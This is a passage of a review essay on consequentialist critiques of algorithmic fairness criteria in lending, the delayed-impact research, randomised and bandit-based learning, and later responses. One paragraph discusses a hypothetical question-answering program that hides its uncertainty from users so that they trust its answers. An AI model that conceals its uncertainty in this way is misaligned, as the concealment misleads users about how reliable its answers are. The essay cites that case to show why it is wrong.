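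Deontologists need not worry about this charge, because they reject consequentialism. The charge is also weaker than it seems against consequentialists. Rule consequentialists judge a rule by the consequences of adopting it, so a rule can be good by their standard without mentioning consequences. A speed limit, for example, doesn't mention accidents, although legislators consider them when they set it. Unawareness might do fairly well if the effort of teaching and enforcing a rule counts, because a loan officer can learn it in a minute and a regulator can check it by looking at what information the system uses. Whether this makes up for its weaknesses is an empirical question. Until somebody compares lenders who follow the rule with lenders who don't, this defence is only a possibility, and Card and Smith are right to ask for more.

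### Three restrictions

Card and Smith call the criteria that refer to outcomes a "severely restricted form" of consequentialism. They cover only the people the bank is deciding about, and only the immediate consequences, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. Using them also presupposes that only one function of the predictions and outcomes, such as the gap in approval rates, matters morally.

The first restriction is clear from the formulas, where every symbol refers to an applicant. The second holds only if "immediate" extends to the end of the loan, because Equations 9 and 10 include repayment, which may be years away. The equations do leave out how the loan affects the borrower's life after that.

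The third objection is overstated. Someone who seeks the most accurate policy that satisfies parity evidently values accuracy too, and a legislator who imposes parity can pursue other goals through other laws. But the objection does apply to anyone who treats meeting a criterion as proof that a policy is good.

The constructed example shows how much these omissions can matter. Suppose the bank can predict repayment perfectly. If it approves exactly those who will repay, it satisfies equal opportunity but not parity, since it approves 80 per cent of older applicants and 50 per cent of younger ones. It can reach parity by also approving 30 younger people who will default, or by refusing 30 older people who would repay. Each repaid loan counts as +1 and each default as −2. Then suppose every loan to a younger applicant also brings their community a benefit worth 3.

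| Policy | Older / younger approved | Parity | Equal opportunity | Score | Score with community benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all who will repay, and nobody else | 80 / 50 | No | Yes | 130 | 280 |
| Also approve 30 younger defaulters | 80 / 80 | Yes | Yes | 70 | 310 |
| Refuse 30 older repayers | 50 / 50 | Yes | No | 100 | 250 |

Without the community benefit, the first policy is best and the second is worst, but with it the second becomes the best. A regulator who checked only for parity would then approve both the best policy and the worst.

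The ranking depends on values that are not part of any criterion. Approving the extra 30 people is worthwhile only if the benefit per loan exceeds 2, the cost of a default. The ranking also depends on which loans produce the benefit. If only repaid loans help the community, the scores are 280, 220 and 250, and the first policy is best again.

### Can a fairness criterion harm the people it protects?

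The best evidence for the second restriction gets one sentence in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, in a review of related work. It comes from Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, who modelled what one round of lending does to borrowers' credit scores. In their simulation a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. If ρ(x) is the probability that someone with score *x* repays, the expected change is

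Δ(x) = 75 × ρ(x) − 150 × (1 − ρ(x))

This is positive only when ρ(x) is above two-thirds. The bank needs a higher probability of repayment to make a profit. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it makes money only on borrowers with more than an 80 per cent chance of repaying, and if the ratio is ten to one, they need a chance of more than about 91 per cent. A bank that simply maximises profit will therefore refuse some people whom a loan would help on average. A fairness criterion can push it to lend to more of the disadvantaged group. The first additional loans raise the group's average score, but loans to people below two-thirds lower it, and enough of them will leave the group worse off than if nobody in it had borrowed.

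Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, comparing white and Black Americans. At the four-to-one ratio, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. At ten to one it did not, because the bank lent more cautiously. Neither equal opportunity nor maximising profit lowered the average at either ratio. They also proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise, lower or leave unchanged the disadvantaged group's average. Equal opportunity can even lead a bank to lend less to that group than it would if it were maximising profit. But both criteria are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay.

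This supports the point about time, but the model shares the other restrictions. It covers only applicants, and it uses credit scores in place of well-being, although a borrower who loses 150 points may have kept the car that got them to work. The model also relies on assumptions about how loans affect scores, though the scores themselves are real.

Later studies complicate the warning. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) adapted the model to ask how much weight a lender should give to fairness, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also assumed that a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points, where Liu and colleagues had assumed no change. When they measured unfairness by the rejection rate of the worse-off group, they found that for any very low weight, some fairer policy was at least as good for both the lender and that group after one round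 of lending, and strictly better for one of them. This held for weights below about 0.09 when repayment added 37.5 points to a score, 0.19 when it added 75, and 0.27 when it added 150. It happens because applicants just below the lender's break-even point who get a loan and repay it return as better risks.

The result depends on how fairness is measured. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead used the gap between the groups, the lender could narrow it by refusing more white applicants, and in their simulation its losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. Their findings also do not refute Liu and colleagues, because they concern a lender's losses and a group's rejection rate, not borrowers' credit scores. In one simulation where scores could only fall, a lender concerned with accuracy did better as it approved more Black applicants, because their defaults made more of its later refusals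 correct.

The results of *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) support judging a policy by its outcomes, which is roughly what Card and Smith recommend, although the paper claims a refutation. In its simulation of repeated lending, an objective based on equal opportunity left 15 to 26 per cent of each group without a single loan, and the disadvantaged group stopped applying. An objective that rewarded wealth created across the group reached almost everyone. The equal-opportunity run is one more case of a criterion that gives disappointing results over time.

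A criterion can also backfire by changing how firms behave, an effect that none of the six formulas measures. According to *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), Fu and colleagues showed in 2022 that requiring equal impact can reduce firms' incentive to invest in accurate models, and so leave everyone worse off, including the protected group.

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. Colleges buy software that flags new students who may not finish, and often can adjust only its output. The researchers built a stand-in for such a system and tried six methods of making its output fairer. The methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because they used group size to identify disadvantage. McConvey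 and colleagues also note little evidence that the help flagged students receive keeps them enrolled. If it doesn't, even a perfectly equal distribution of flags would do students little good.

### "Fatally flawed"

Card and Smith conclude that the existing proposals are "fatally flawed" in numerous ways. Their next sentence makes the milder claim that nobody has adequately justified any of them. A criterion that lacks an adequate justification may still work. The evidence from lending supports the milder claim well. It does not support the harsher one, because the same criterion helps in some conditions and harms in others.

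No policy can be shown to meet this standard fully, because by Card and Smith's own account people will not agree on what to value and cannot foresee the distant effects of their actions. A bank that drops parity and just maximises profit has no better justification by this standard, and neither does one that leaves every decision to its loan officers. Lack of a full justification is therefore not a reason to abandon a criterion. It is more useful to ask which available policy has the best evidence behind it.

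Card and Smith find it understandable that researchers settled for fixed constraints and short-term effects they could measure, and they accept that many difficulties of consequentialism also apply to machine learning. They say parity might widen access to credit for people whom lenders have historically excluded. They cite the subprime mortgage crisis as an example of the harm careless lending can do, but add that it was not directly connected to fairness and that they are not predicting disaster from any particular criterion.

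Card and Smith's claim to have written the first explicitly consequentialist critique is probably true as worded, but modest. Liu and colleagues had already written in 2018 that a rigorous argument that the criteria protect disadvantaged groups "is often lacking", which is close to the essay's conclusion. Card and Smith also cite Hu and Chen, who warned that satisfying a definition of fairness does not guarantee justice, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who examined costs to the community in criminal justice. The essay adds an ethical theory that connects these complaints, and a list of restrictions that makes it easier to see what a given study has left out.

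### Five recommendations

Card and Smith do not propose a criterion of their own. They draw five pieces of advice from consequentialism:

1. Consider outcomes broadly, including effects on communities as well as on the people whom a system classifies.
2. Seek out many perspectives on what is desirable, in order to understand the range of opinion and not to feed a utilitarian calculation.
3. Direct efforts towards the worst off, because extra resources do more for them, but don't presume to know what is best for them.
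4. Take later effects into account. Sweeping laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, may matter especially here, because they will partly determine what people may measure.
5. Set a high standard for any policy that places a definite burden on people now for the sake of a possible gain in the future.

A deontologist could accept most of these recommendations, and a bank could use them to decide what to find out, though not which applicants to approve. In the constructed example, the bank would ask younger applicants and their neighbours whether another 30 loans would bring new businesses or only debt. The last two recommendations conflict in that case, because the defaults would come soon and the community's gain would come later, if at all. Under the fifth, the bank would wait until it had good evidence that the gain exceeds 2 per loan.

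## Randomised decisions, learning and the essay's later use

A bank learns who repays only by lending, so if it waits for good evidence before lending more widely, it may never get that evidence. It could instead approve some doubtful applicants at random and see whether they repay. Card and Smith discuss this idea near the end of *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, where they ask what role learning could have in consequentialism. They see its appeal but mostly warn against it.

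### Lending at random in order to learn

In reinforcement learning, this problem is called the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Exploiting means taking the option that looks best on present evidence, and exploring means trying another option to learn from the result. A lender that never explores can repeat the same mistake for years, but exploring all the time would stop it from using what it learns.

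A constructed example extends the earlier case of the bank that approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and refuses 400. Among those refused, 200 have no credit history and 200 have defaulted before. The bank picks 25 people at random from each group and lends to them. Of those without a history, 22 repay, and of the past defaulters, 10 do. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4, the bank gains 10 on the people without a history and loses 50 on the past defaulters, so the experiment costs it 40. But it now has reason to think it was wrong to refuse people without a history. If 88 per cent of them repay, lending to 200 a year would earn 80.

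With only 25 loans, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the repayment rate runs from about 70 to 96 per cent. The bank breaks even at 80 per cent, so it would have to make many more loans to be sure that the rate is high enough. Meanwhile, 18 people have defaulted on loans that the bank would normally have refused.

Card and Smith find some appeal in the idea that people have a duty to improve their understanding of the world as well as to act on it. They compare experiments to investments in the future, since experiments put people at a disadvantage now to improve later decisions. Companies already run such experiments when they show different versions of a website to random visitors. Randomness can also make a system harder to manipulate, and people who think fairness means an equal chance may value randomness for its own sake.

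Several researchers had proposed using randomness to make decisions fairer over time. Kroll and colleagues suggested adding it to hiring algorithms to reduce their bias, and Barabas and colleagues wanted to use it to study the causes of crime. Joseph and colleagues designed a program that learns whom to lend to while meeting a fairness condition throughout. In *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023), Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett call this condition meritocratic because the program must favour a better option over a worse one, despite uncertainty about how good each is. A lender that cannot yet tell which of two applicants is the better risk would therefore have to give both the same chance.

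### Why Card and Smith distrust it

Their first concern is who gets to weigh present harm against future benefits. In the constructed example, the bank decides how many risky loans to make, but the borrowers who default suffer much of the harm. The benefits go to the bank and later applicants.

They also doubt that the method would work. Reinforcement learning has done extremely well in games and online advertising, but it generally needs a stable environment, a limited set of actions, a clear reward and a very large amount of data. Card and Smith expect most areas of policy to have none of these. For instance, repayment rates measured in a boom may be useless in a recession.

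Many of the fairness proposals use a simplified form of reinforcement learning called a bandit problem. Nashed and colleagues say that a program in a bandit problem chooses a single action rather than a sequence, and that fairness methods are hard to extend from one setting to the other. A lender using this simplification assumes that today's loans do not change who applies next year, but a neighbourhood with many new borrowers or defaulters may send the bank quite different applicants.

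Randomised decisions can also harm participants. Someone who receives a loan they cannot afford may suffer badly, even if the bank learns something useful from the default.

Card and Smith nevertheless accept randomised clinical trials, which they note medicine requires. They think medicine is special because people agree on its aims of saving lives and reducing suffering, findings are likely to hold for other patients, and established safeguards protect participants. They consider randomised trials in development economics a harder case. Such a trial can provide good evidence that a programme worked in one place, but it is less clear that it would work elsewhere.

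Medical ethicists often also require equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Card and Smith cite an article on equipoise by Benjamin Freedman but do not use the idea, though it would make their point about harm more precise. The bank in the example had real doubts about applicants without a credit history, but it had good reason to expect past defaulters to default again. If it had experimented only on applicants without a history, it would have gained 10 instead of losing 40, and 3 people would have defaulted instead of 18.

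Card and Smith conclude that people should be "highly skeptical" of any attempt to base policies for complex social problems on randomisation. This is a convincing warning against letting a program run lending policy by trial and error, but a less convincing objection to a single, limited trial of one rule, which does not need a massive amount of data or a numerical reward that covers everything of value. A bank could test a new approval rule in 20 randomly chosen branches and compare defaults, savings and complaints with those in 20 others.

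The scepticism about randomised trials is also in tension with the rest of the essay. Card and Smith fault the fairness criteria because nobody has shown what their consequences would be, and randomised trials are among the best ways to find out. Doubts about whether a result will hold elsewhere apply at least as strongly to the alternatives, such as studying past loans or adopting a policy everywhere at once. Card and Smith accept that randomisation can be an important tool in "relatively static, generalizable domains", so the disagreement is partly about how many policy questions belong to such domains.

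### Rides to court

In *Learning to Be Fair* (2021, revised 2024), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues make the most developed attempt to build a method on consequentialist lines. They ask how a public defender's office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, should distribute free rides to court. A client who misses a court date may face an arrest warrant and then weeks or months in jail.

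A simple approach is to estimate how much a ride would raise each client's chance of appearing, divide by the cost of the ride, and give rides to the clients with the highest ratios until the money runs out. But this favours people who live near the courthouse. In Santa Clara County, California, Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away than white residents. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues modelled the effect using 22,283 of the county's cases from 2017 to 2019. They assumed that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone who received one would appear. With a budget of $80,000, the simple approach spent an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

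Their alternative starts by asking the people responsible what they want. Those preferences go into a utility function, which gives each policy π a score:

U(π) = 𝔼[r] − Σ (over groups g) λ_g × |average spending in group g − average spending overall|

Here *r* is the value of what happens to one client, which may depend on whether they got a ride, whether they appeared in court and how much they stood to lose. The second part penalises unequal spending, and λ_g sets the size of the penalty. If *r* is 1 for an appearance and 0 for a missed date, then λ_g = 0.004, the value in the main simulation, makes a one-dollar gap between a group's spending and the average count as much as four missed dates per 1,000 clients.

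Chohlas-Wood and colleagues then find the highest-scoring policy that the office can afford by solving a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve quickly because every quantity in it is a weighted sum. The unknowns are the probabilities that each type of client will receive each kind of help. The absolute value in the penalty is not a weighted sum, so they replace it with an extra variable that must be at least as large as the gap in either direction. With 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five kinds of help, the calculation takes a second or two. They also prove that the problem becomes computationally intractable in general if the utility function can take any form.

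If the only choice is between a ride and nothing, and each client belongs to one group, the best policy is for the office to rank the clients within each group by benefit per dollar and serve those above a cut-off, which may differ between groups. So two clients who differ only in ethnicity may get different decisions. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the law often forbids this, and suggest that officials might use geography or income instead.

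They surveyed 136 Americans about an imaginary district with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where the Black residents live farther from the courthouse. The vast majority would accept fewer court appearances overall to give Black clients more rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted to give Black clients about half the rides, though opinions varied widely within each party.

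The survey shows that such preferences exist, but it does not settle whose should count. The respondents were members of the public, not clients who might go to jail. Card and Smith advised against feeding people's views into a utilitarian calculation, but Chohlas-Wood and colleagues need a single function. Someone therefore has to decide how to combine the preferences of a Democrat who wants 60 per cent of the rides to go to Black clients with those of another who wants 40 per cent.

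### Learning while helping

An office that starts a new programme does not know how much rides will help. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues prefer to test this with an adaptive trial, which changes the odds of each kind of help as results come in. An ordinary randomised trial fixes those odds, so the office would keep spending money on clients who turn out not to benefit.

One version uses upper confidence bounds. For each type of client and each kind of help, the program estimates the range of plausible results and takes a figure near the top. It solves the linear programme with these optimistic figures to choose the help for the next client, then updates its estimates when it learns whether the client appeared. If the program has seldom tried rides for clients in a distant suburb, the range for them is wide and its top is high, so the program is more likely to offer them rides. If the rides then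 do little good, the estimate falls and the program spends the money elsewhere. Another version, Thompson sampling, uses a random draw from the plausible range instead of a figure near the top.

They compared the methods in 2,000 simulated experiments, each with 1,000 white and Vietnamese clients who could receive a ride, a public transport voucher or nothing. The budget was $5 per person. Both versions achieved much more during the experiment than an ordinary randomised trial and ended with better policies. Stopping the randomised trial early and switching to the policy that then looked best reduced the losses but produced a worse policy. The office learned about as much from cheaper trials, such as one that gave rides to 2 per cent of clients and vouchers to another 2 per cent, but fewer people were helped during those trials.

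The penalty reduced the inequality in spending without removing it. With upper confidence bounds, spending per Vietnamese client was $3.36 below the $5 average when the penalty was zero and $2.21 below it when λ_g was 0.004. This is consistent with the stated preference, since a λ_g of 0.004 represents only a mild preference for equality, but a Vietnamese client might still find the result unfair.

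These results suggest that an experiment can harm its participants less than a standard trial would. They do not resolve the doubt about stability, because nobody in the simulations received a real ride, and the simulated clients followed a model that the researchers had specified. Real clients may behave differently. The $7.40 and $5.38 figures assume that a ride guarantees an appearance, but Chohlas-Wood and colleagues themselves cite a medical trial suggesting that offering rides to everyone may not improve attendance.

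The method removes one of the three restrictions that Card and Smith found in the standard criteria, the assumption that a single function of predictions and outcomes is all that matters morally. An office can value appearances, equal spending and the special needs of some clients at once, and see how much of one it would have to give up to get more of another. The other two restrictions largely remain. The utility function in the simulation has no term for a client's children or employer, and it measures nothing after a court appearance a few weeks later. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say that they focus on immediate effects on the people served, and cite Card and Smith as saying that the approach could in theory include effects on society over time.

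The set of options is also narrow. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues observe that discouraging judges from issuing warrants when people miss court might be simpler and more effective. A linear programme can compare only the options someone has put into it, whereas Card and Smith ask decision makers to consider every option, including not using an automated system.

*Learning to Be Fair* does not answer the essay's scepticism about randomised policy. Rides to court are unusually well suited to experiments because there are few options, the result is clear within weeks and a free ride seldom hurts anyone. Lending is less suitable in all three respects, since a loan can go wrong years later and ruin the borrower.

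### Other responses to the essay

Few publications discuss *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, and most that do give it only a sentence or two. Nothing from 2025 or 2026 appears to examine its argument at length. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) calls it "a rare example" of discussion about the moral basis of fairness constraints. The same article distinguishes people who treat such constraints as ends in themselves from consequentialists, who can treat them only as potentially useful rules of thumb. It considers both positions defensible in principle, which is a gentler conclusion than "fatally flawed".

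Prabhumoye, Boldt and colleagues (2020) respond more fully in *Case Study*. They apply deontology to programs that process language, the kind of treatment Card and Smith had asked others to give rival theories. They call the essay a "kindred spirit" because it also tries to make an ethical theory concrete, but describe its methods as "somewhat orthogonal" to their own. Card and Smith survey a whole theory, whereas Prabhumoye and colleagues use two principles to find ethical problems in particular systems.

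They give three reasons for choosing deontology. They find it convincing in itself because its rights and duties protect every person. It also fits the legal idea that the same rules bind everyone. Finally, it is more tractable, because core rights and duties do not depend on the situation, whereas an act utilitarian has to evaluate the full consequences of each action.

Under one of their principles, which comes from Kant, an action is wrong if the reasons for it would no longer make sense if everyone acted that way. They apply it to a program that answers questions and hides its uncertainty because users will trust the answer anyway. If all such programs did this, they argue, users would stop trusting them, and the reason for hiding the uncertainty would disappear. But this argument relies on a prediction about how users would react. Predicting this is easier than forecasting every effect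 of one program, but it is still a forecast, so the advantage in tractability is smaller than it seems.

Their other principle, respect for autonomy through informed consent, would require the bank to tell the 50 borrowers in the constructed example that it had chosen them at random, despite doubts about whether they could repay. Card and Smith mention safeguards for patients but do not discuss informed consent for randomised lending, or whether it would make such an experiment acceptable. A consequentialist would value consent mainly for its effects, for example because borrowers who know the risk can refuse it.

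*Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (Tomczak, 2023) makes minor use of the essay. The economist and philosopher Adam Smith thought that people judge their own conduct better by imagining how an impartial observer would see it, and Tomczak asks whether a machine could help play that role. Tomczak accurately cites Card and Smith for the claim that consequentialism has a "separate set of issues", but also writes that consequentialism requires a precise definition of fairness, which nothing in the essay supports. The essay's equations require a way to value outcomes, but they need not include fairness.

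Quadrianto, Schuller and Lattimore (2021) summarise the essay in one paragraph of *Ethical Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, their introduction to the collection of articles in which it appeared. The summary therefore isn't evidence of wider interest in the essay.

Narayanan's attack on the field, *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), reaches some of the same conclusions as Card and Smith by a different route. Narayanan argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a vague relationship with what happens to people. He traces the argument to lectures, a course on the limits of prediction, and growing disillusionment while co-writing a textbook on fairness, so the similarity is not evidence that Card and Smith influenced it.

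Narayanan asks readers to imagine that journalists had found no racial disparity in the COMPAS risk scores. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed, arguing that the state owes everyone respect as a responsible agent. Card and Smith's approach would count the suffering that detention causes and the crimes it prevents, but this objection about respect is closer to deontology. Narayanan's criticism is broader in this respect because it covers wrongs that do not depend on the balance of consequences.

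Narayanan's main complaint about automated hiring tools is that many may not work. One program that rates job applicants from video gave much higher scores to the same recording after someone digitally added a bookshelf. A company could equalise such a program's pass rates across groups and still learn nothing about who would do the job well. Narayanan calls work on the program's fairness "a bandage for a bandage" because the program itself distracts from a broken hiring process.

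Narayanan wants researchers to study whole organisations with the methods of social science, and wants people to have better ways to challenge decisions. The Netherlands used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud without giving them a proper chance to appeal, and the scandal brought down the government. Narayanan is less sure whether the push for fairer algorithms has made matters worse or just failed to improve them. Many scholars say small improvements delay deeper reform, but this is hard to test.
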